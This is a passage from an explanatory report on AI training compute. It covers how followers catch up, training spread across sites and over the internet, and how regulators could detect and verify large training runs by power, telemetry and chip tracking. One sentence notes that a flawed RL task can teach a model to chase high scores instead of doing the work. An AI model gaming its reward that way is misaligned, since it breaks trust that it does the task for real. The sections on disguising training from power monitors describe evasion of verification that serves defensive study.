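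Distillation helps a developer catch up with the leaders but is much less useful for overtaking them, because it requires a better model to copy. It also works best when that model is available to the public. If the leaders kept their strongest models for internal use, followers could learn only from weaker ones.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This can make a model much more capable without any improvement in its pretraining loss, the error in predicting text at the end of the first stage. Kaplan's charts include several of OpenAI's models:

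| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well before reinforcement learning, but o3 scores 22 points higher. It also beats GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was clearly better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change in the wider field, where the best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

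At first, this lowered the barrier to entry. A company could take an existing model, even one that another developer had pretrained and released, and improve it greatly with a modest amount of extra compute. If reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a training run's compute, a developer can do ten times as much and increase the total compute by only 9%.

Scaling up reinforcement learning becomes expensive once it is a large part of the run. If it already takes half of the compute, using ten times as much makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. The forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that xAI had nearly reached this point with Grok 4 in 2025. Developers also need many good tasks with reliable scoring. Anthropic uses thousands of sets of tasks, and a mistake in even one of them can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing the work properly. A small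 company may find it harder to build these tasks than to rent the chips.

### Computing power spent at inference

Reasoning models can also use more computing power when they answer. A model that writes a longer chain of thought, tries several solutions or works alongside copies of itself often solves problems it would otherwise get wrong. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) observes that some recent models keep improving even when they use far more computing power on one task than they ever did in training, while earlier models stopped improving at about the amount they had trained with.

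The number of chips a developer has therefore affects what its models can do, even after training. Two companies could download the same open-weight model, but the one with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies or run each copy for much longer. It could solve harder problems with the same parameters and generate more solutions as training data for its next model.

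Inference capacity is scarce as well. Epoch AI estimated in June that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. Smaller developers compete with the leaders' customers for this capacity, so a cheaper training run doesn't help them much if they can't afford to serve the model.

### Why better methods may favor large developers

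The table of the two developers assumed that both get the same benefit from a new method. That may overstate the small developer's benefit, because some methods help much only in large runs. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture-of-experts design makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but saves only about 10% of the compute at 10²⁰, so a small developer would have little reason to use it.

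Measurements at the frontier can hide this difference. Davidson thinks companies compare the compute used for their newest model with what last year's methods would have needed to match it. Suppose a company used 10²⁵ FLOP for its 2025 model and 3 × 10²⁵ for its 2026 model, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer one. The company would report a gain of 3.3×. But if it tried the new methods at the 2025 model's scale, it might find a gain of only 2.5×. Davidson considers this bias small between one year's models and the next, but it could be much larger between developers whose budgets differ by a factor of 61.

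Patel and Han's results support the same conclusion. If the small developer's methods improved only 1.9-fold a year, as theirs did, the developer would need more than four and a half years, instead of two, to match the large developer's first model. But Patel and Han's runs were 100,000 times smaller than even the small developer's, so the real delay is probably between those two figures.

Large fleets may also find new methods faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

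research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

By this formula, a company with 23 times another's R&D compute and the same research labor would make progress about four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is sound, since researchers can't tell which ideas work until they test them. The advantage should grow as AI models do more of the research, because a developer can then use its chips to add labor as well as run experiments.

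The leaders' own methods seem to have improved very quickly recently. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the previous three years. Capability scores haven't sped up nearly as much, and OpenAI's test set is small, so the figure may exaggerate the change. If OpenAI has found much better methods, only OpenAI will benefit from them for as long as they stay secret.

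Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. These views are compatible because a developer can keep each run small by using a lot of compute to learn how to make runs efficient.

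Others have followed the leaders closely, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the leaders can keep this advantage. A company working alone with one twenty-third of the leader's R&D compute and a similar amount of research labor would need about four years to discover what the leader finds in one. The best open-weight developers are only months behind, so they must be getting most of their methods from others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that even methods a company has discovered but not yet used can leak or be stolen. A developer with few chips can probably keep following as long as it can get methods from others. If the leaders became much better at protecting their methods and stopped selling access to their best models, that developer would have to do far more of the research itself and would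 need many more chips.

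## Training across several sites and over the internet

Most of the clusters described so far stand on one campus, but training doesn't require that. Groups of chips that use data parallelism exchange only gradients, so the groups can be far apart if the link between them is fast enough. Large companies have begun to spread single runs over several of their own sites, connected by dedicated fiber. Much smaller groups pool chips over ordinary internet connections to train models that none of them could afford alone. The two efforts share some methods, but the largest internet-trained model used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known frontier run.

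### Why companies link their campuses

The main reason to train across several sites is power. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues found continue, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, explains why so much power is hard to get in one place. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, thought that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid took over 55 months, and even the strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Using several smaller sites in different grid regions avoids much of this difficulty.

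Developers also can't keep lengthening their training runs. Frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than nine months make little economic sense, so further growth in training compute will have to come from more or faster chips.

In the documented cases, the sites were mostly close together. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though outsiders don't know how many or how far apart. Google later split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. SemiAnalysis expected four Google campuses around Omaha, the farthest about 50 miles from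 the others, to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. In May 2025, however, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft plans to run training jobs across several regions of its cloud, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer. Those deals are good evidence that Microsoft intends to follow through, but linking sites can go wrong, as SpaceX reportedly found with Colossus 1.

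Suppliers now sell equipment for training across several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all pursuing networks that join clusters in different regions. Smaller cloud companies can link sites too. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes one that rents out two data centers 83 km apart as a single cluster, connected by 12 strands of leased fiber.

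Many current training runs don't need more than one campus, though. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days if all its chips worked together at 40% utilization, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. Linking campuses would matter most for runs hundreds of times larger, or for a company whose available chips are spread across several sites.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

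In an article, Epoch AI estimates what a very large training run across linked sites would require. Its scenario places data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW to spare, and connects them with 4,800 km of fiber. Together they would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 30% utilization, those chips could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times what xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run known at the time.

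The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps and each must finish in 4.8 seconds. The sites exchange gradients after every step. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, they have to do it in about a quarter of a second, which has two parts:

- **Distance.** Light needs 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network.
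- **Data.** At 16 bits each, 72 trillion gradients come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link of 6 petabits per second carries them in 0.19 seconds.

The total is about 0.22 seconds. A link of that speed has thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, yet Epoch AI estimates that all the fiber and switches would cost $410 million. The data centers and their racks would cost about $240 billion.

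The weakest assumption is the batch size, because it extrapolates the *Power Lines* fit from small models to a vastly larger one. If the useful batch were five times smaller, each step would have to take less than a second, and the network would need about five times the capacity to keep the delay near 6%. By Epoch AI's unit costs, that would raise the network's price to roughly $1 billion, if a thicker cable costs no more to lay. Even $10 billion, the size of Microsoft's fiber deals, would add only 4% to the cost of the data centers and racks. A company that can afford the chips can therefore probably afford the network.

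Epoch AI still expects companies to choose one large campus when they can get the power, and to link sites mainly when they need more than 10 GW. Each long link adds a point of failure, fiber across state lines needs many permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that single campuses could reach 1–5 GW by 2030, and networks of sites 2–45 GW.

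### How sites can train mostly alone

Participants on the ordinary internet can't exchange gradients after every step, because a large run would then take thousands of years. An older method called local SGD (for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimizer) reduces the number of exchanges. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for H steps, with an ordinary "inner" optimizer.
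3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only this net change.
4. The sites average the changes, update the shared model and start the next round from it.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the next round starts from 0.92.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, improved the last step. They treated the average change as if it were a gradient and gave it to a second, "outer" optimizer:

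Δ = average over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The outer optimizer has momentum, so it carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds had also lowered the parameter in the example, it could end up below 0.92. Using this optimizer gave much better models than plain averaging. In the original experiment, eight workers trained a language model on web text as well as standard training, while communicating 500 times less.

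Researchers have since shrunk the messages as well. With SparseLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo, a site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each takes 14 bits, two for the value and twelve for its position, so a message is 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit numbers. The site saves the changes it leaves out and adds them to the next round's changes. If it also sends only once every 30 steps, it sends about 4,400 times less data than in standard training. Another variant, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the link never carries the whole model at once.

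Rounding errors can build up, however. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber, with each value sent in 4 bits. After 640 rounds, the model's error was 86% higher than with a perfect link because the shared model and the sites' copies had drifted apart. The extra error disappeared when the central hub applied the same rounded update as the sites. The model had only 22,000 parameters, so the result mostly shows what can go wrong.

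### What sites lose by training alone

A site that trains alone fits the model to its own text, and an average of several such models is usually worse than one model trained on everything together. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from published tests that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further factor of eight cost the same again, n sites would need

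1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute as one site. That is about 2.5 times for 100 sites and 6 times for 10,000.

Nobody has trained a model across 10,000 sites, but *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested DiLoCo with 128 workers on a small model of 178 million parameters. The final loss was about 16% higher than with standard training. A better way of combining the workers' changes reduced the gap to 9.7%, which is still large for a language model.

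Larger models also seem to need more frequent exchanges. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), going 1,000 steps between exchanges made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The 500-fold saving in the original experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a large run can save by exchanging less often. In the larger runs described below, sites trained for 24 to 100 steps between exchanges and recovered some of the lost saving by sending smaller messages.

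### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google has adapted the method for its own data centers. In plain DiLoCo, all the sites must wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that removes this wait. Groups of chips called learners train independently and send parts of the model to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer combines whatever has arrived after a short grace period, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. The model is split into 24 parts, and the learners exchange one part with the syncer at each step, in rotation. A learner that breaks down misses some rounds and catches up later.

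The Google team tested this mostly against simulated failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training that can continue with fewer chips. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (3 × 10²² FLOP), averaged 69.8% on text tests under these conditions, compared with 69.7% for the standard method. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched standard training.

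*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have been. In Google's simulations, training across eight data centers needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth instead of 198. A company could get such a link without laying new fiber. But these models are tiny by frontier standards, and the losses from averaging stay small because there are only eight learners.

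### Models trained over the internet

As of March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest model that participants had trained together over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants took part overall, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. A scoring program tested each submission on a small sample of text, rejected those that didn't help, and rewarded useful work through a blockchain.

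| Model | Participants | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 at once | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000× |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Approved only | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700× |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 at once | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000× |
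| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 in total | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000× |

Covenant-72B is also much better than its predecessors. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with four options per question, it scores 67%. INTELLECT-1 scores 33%, and Consilience scores 24%, which is no better than guessing. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster in 2023 with almost twice the compute, scores 66%. Training data improved a lot between the two runs, so this comparison can't show how much efficiency Covenant-72B lost by training over the internet.

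Each of its participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, and a server full of such chips typically costs several hundred thousand dollars. Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 participants, each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, for a utilization (the share of time spent computing) of 94.5%. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with their assumption that participants download at no more than 500 Mbit/s. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The real connections were probably several times faster.

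Pluralis-8B comes closer to ordinary people pooling their machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training it in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards whose owners joined and left throughout. Such cards have too little memory to hold the whole model, so the team divided its layers into seven stages. They also compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. No participant ever had all the parameters. Even over home connections, the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster, but it used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

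Reinforcement learning may work better over the internet than pretraining does, because participants can generate attempts at a task with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the text. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, but returned to a central cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### Distance from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about one-thousandth of the training compute of frontier models. Since 2020, training compute had grown about 20-fold a year for internet runs and about fivefold a year for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap must have been several hundred thousand-fold in 2020 and would close in another five and a half years.

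Recent growth has been slower. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute used for the largest internet training run grew eightfold, or nearly fivefold a year. Frontier training compute grew at about the same rate, so the gap hardly narrowed. The gap looks smaller when Covenant-72B is compared with the many 2026 Claude models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or at most about 210 times as much as Covenant-72B, but only because those runs were smaller than outsiders had expected.

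The gap in total computing power is much wider. Seventeen participants with eight B200s each have about 340 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 5,000 times as many. Volunteers could narrow the gap in final training runs and still have almost no computing power left for experiments.

The potential size of internet training runs depends mostly on how many chips people will contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, once reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day run would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI's more hopeful comparison is with Bitcoin, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a site of about 1 GW and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin machines have few uses besides mining, while owners of AI chips can rent them to developers, so a training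 network would have to match the market price. Epoch AI doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade.

### Who gains

Linking campuses mostly helps companies that already own several. The hyperscalers have most of the world's AI computing capacity, and they can afford the fiber and the engineers. Decoupled DiLoCo would also let them use capacity that now sits idle. When Google's team quadrupled the number of learners for half of a run's computation, the run took 38% less time, with the same total computation and no loss of quality.

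Developers that rent their chips could benefit too. Anthropic uses sites belonging to Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and it would depend less on any one company if it could combine those sites in one training run. This is speculative, because Google has so far mixed only different generations of its own chips.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that centralized clusters are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Dispersing the hardware would therefore weaken rules that rely on spotting large sites.

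Internet training lets universities, small companies and owners of spare servers build models they control jointly, but for now they can get more compute from a donation. The Marin project is training an open model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token, on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This one donation would therefore provide about five times the compute that all the participants in Covenant-72B contributed.

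## How a large training run can be detected and checked

Frontier training is hard to hide because it takes so many chips. The 29,000 H100s that can do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days draw about 20 megawatts before cooling. If clock rates had kept rising, 1,700 chips would have been enough, and they could fit in a corner of an ordinary warehouse.

Overseeing such runs requires knowing three things: where the large clusters are, whether a given cluster is training a model, and whether the training is what its owner declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way and points out that the whole system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will cheat wherever inspectors are least likely to notice.

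How hard a training run is to check also depends on who owns the cluster. A company under domestic law has good reason to keep accurate records, since false ones can bring fines or prosecution. A rival state could spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors. Much of the research on verification focuses on rival states, so a method that fails against a state may still be good enough for a national regulator.

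### Finding the clusters

Epoch AI has the fullest public map of AI data centers. In September 2026 the map covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By late November it covered 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 GW of computing equipment. The estimated coverage had risen to 46% by early December, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

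Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find a site and estimate its size. They usually start from a news report or a company announcement, or notice an unfamiliar building while studying satellite images of its neighbor. Three things distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. The cooling units also reveal how much power the computers inside can use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat:

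power of computing equipment = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Computing equipment that draws 100 MW contains roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, so analysts can use the number of fans to estimate the number of chips.

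Where the analysts had another power estimate for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Permits help catch such mistakes, because American builders normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and power.

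Satellite images still leave large gaps. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, and many sites below 100 MW never make the news. The images also don't show who rents the chips. These gaps exist even though most of the companies on Epoch AI's map aren't trying to hide.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for data centers would work against a government trying to hide them. They think it might work if the search only had to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but they prefer tracking the chips themselves.

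Monitoring the electricity grid can also reveal unknown sites, including very small ones. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looked at groups of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With the rest of the servers and the cooling, such a group uses about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. It also runs day and night, while most businesses close in the evening. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, only six had a load nearly as steady as that of an AI cluster.

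Utilities already look for loads smaller than a large training run. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, to help find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing electricity at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20–40 kW each. The utility there compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on the customers' meters in that part, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

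Grid data can't single out every site, so inspectors would also have to visit some in person. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States where 16 chips might escape notice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 130 such groups. If inspectors visit n places at random, the chance that they miss all 130 is

(1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ

which falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so this is a realistic number. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs only 13 groups, it rises to about 24,000 a year.

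These figures assume that inspectors never overlook chips and that the grid data have not been falsified. The second assumption is reasonable in the inspectors' own country but not in a rival state that runs its own grid. The method also does not cover sites that generate their own power.

### The rhythm of synchronized training

The chips in an ordinary training run all exchange gradients at the same time and use less power while they do, so the cluster's power use rises and falls with every training step. Chips used to answer users' questions have no common schedule, so their combined power use has no steady rhythm.

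In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied whether a meter on a data center's power supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. They simulated the power use because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. In their model, a training step takes about a second, and power drops by roughly 30% while the chips exchange data.

The main difficulty is that a training run's rhythm drifts, because a single overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for hours. A standard test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly regular runs, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

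Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for the best path from one piece to the next:

score = (total contrast along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of pieces

A real rhythm scores well because it stands out in every piece and changes slowly. Random noise may stand out in one piece, but the strongest frequency in the next piece is usually different, so the path incurs the penalty.

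With a meter that took two or more readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. It also falsely flagged 1% of five-minute windows at sites without a large training run. The meter must not average its readings over more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would smooth out the rhythm it is meant to record.

The team also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In a test with a small model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train the model equally well by 93%. If the increase were the same for a large run, 10²⁶ FLOP of useful training over 100 days would take about 56,000 H100s with the disguise, compared with 29,000 without it.

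Nobody has yet repeated these results with a real cluster. The researchers designed the simulated inference load themselves, and there may be better disguises than the eight they tried. The search covers only rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, or steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while each step of Meta's Llama 3 run took about six seconds. Longer recordings would let a verifier look for slower rhythms, but the published detection rates don't apply to those rhythms.

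### Why a single alarm means little

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can leave an agency with many false alarms to respond to. Each site has 288 five-minute windows a day, so an agency watching 100 sites would check 28,800 windows. It would get about 288 false alarms a day even if none of the sites was training anything large.

Now suppose one of the 100 sites is training in secret, without a disguise. It sets off about 276 alarms a day, while the other 99 sites set off about 285 false alarms between them. Any single alarm is then about as likely to be false as true, but the agency can easily identify the site by adding up each site's alarms over the day.

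| What one site is doing | Windows flagged | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run | 1% | 3 |
| Undisguised training | at least 96% | 276 or more |
| Training with the strongest disguise, on average | 27% | 78 |
| The same disguise, in the 15 hardest cases of 200 | 2% or less | 6 or fewer |

Some disguised runs still go undetected after a full day because six alarms in that time aren't many more than the three expected by chance.

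Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows in a way that lets the agency keep watching without accumulating false alarms. For each window, they calculate p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The test converts each window's p-value into a factor. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.7, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The test multiplies these factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. At a site without training, the factors average 1, and the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the agency watches. Across 100 sites, the expected total is at most 0.1 false alarms, instead of 288 a day. The 87% detection rate over a day comes from this stricter test.

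The guarantee holds only if false alarms in different windows are independent, and at a real site they may not be. The method detects any steady rhythm, including those that a large batch of inference jobs or a graphics card's built-in power controller can produce. A site with such a rhythm would set off false alarms all day, and pooling them would make them look like overwhelming evidence of training. An agency would need recordings of each site's normal operation and a way to ask the owner for an explanation before accusing anyone.

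### Measurements closer to the chip

In April 2026, Ansari complained in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured how often power monitoring wrongly identifies other work as training. Several studies have since measured this, but only in simulations or on a few chips at a time.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power use, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated programs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Its accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which it hadn't seen before. The largest machine in the study had eight chips. In a cluster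 of 100,000 chips doing only inference, a 3% error rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment, although a large hidden run would involve many more.

A cloud company could use this method on its customers today, because it controls the machines that collect the readings. Inspecting the cloud company itself is harder, since the company could alter the readings before passing them on. An inspector would need chips or attached devices that keep the company from tampering with the readings.

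A sensor outside the chip avoids some of this difficulty. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The inspector first records the current while the chip does its declared work, then looks for departures from that recording, so the method needs no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training. On the test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

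That result is excellent for a single chip, but with a probe on each of 29,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would again have to look for many alarms at once. The method also depends on a reliable first recording. If the inspector forgets to record an idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly while the chip is idle, which makes the mistake easy to notice. But if the owner has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

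Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognize them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group generating 100,000 tokens of text a second would send less than half a megabyte a second. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for Llama 3 405B would take about a month and a half. Ordinary network equipment, cameras and inspections would be enough to enforce the limit. But the limit would hinder permitted work with images and video, and it becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between sites.

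### Counting chips and chip-hours

None of these sensors helps with chips that the inspectors don't know about. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the countries that make AI chips track every one from the factory onward, so that nobody can build a secret stock. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that governments could set up a register of chips' owners and locations in less than a year.

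Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips and moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. A register would have to start with reports from the chips' owners, and smugglers won't report theirs.

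A chip could also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message and measures how long the answer takes. At the speed of light in fiber, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km away. Using several servers narrows down the area and can often identify the country. The answer must carry a digital signature that only this chip can make. If someone extracts the secret key behind the signature, another machine can answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart weren't sure that it would withstand an attack by a state, and they expected reliable location checks to be two to four years away.

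Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records on rented chips for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies calculate each customer's computing use from the number of chips, their peak speed, the time in use and the utilization, and report the totals to the US government twice a year. A 100-day run could end before the report arrived, so the reports would be more useful as evidence afterward than as a warning. If a customer used several providers, the government would have to add up their reports to find the customer's total.

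A cloud provider's rental records show chip-hours fairly exactly but computation only roughly. A customer who rents 29,000 H100s for 100 days uses about 70 million chip-hours. That comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization but 7.5 × 10²⁵ at 30%, and the provider may not know which utilization the customer achieved.

In compute accounting, inspectors start from everything a cluster could have done and subtract the work that its owner has declared and they have been able to confirm. If the rest is too small for a forbidden run, the owner has shown that no such run took place. The arithmetic gets harder as fleets grow:

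| Fleet | Chip-hours per year | Share that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes | Share that inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 876 million | 8% | More than 92% |
| 1.7 million H100-equivalents, like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | 15 billion | 0.5% | More than 99.5% |

Baker and colleagues think that sensors outside the chips can work only where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's, even a 1% error could hide two large training runs. The concentration of computing power in a few companies makes the owners easy to identify, but it also makes a single run easier to miss within each company's larger fleet.

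A power meter can't close this gap by itself. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on factors the owner controls, such as the kind of arithmetic and the clock speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that a meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors have to examine the computation to confirm that.

### Re-running part of a declared run

Training is repeatable enough for inspectors to check a sample of it. In Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints. A check then goes as follows:

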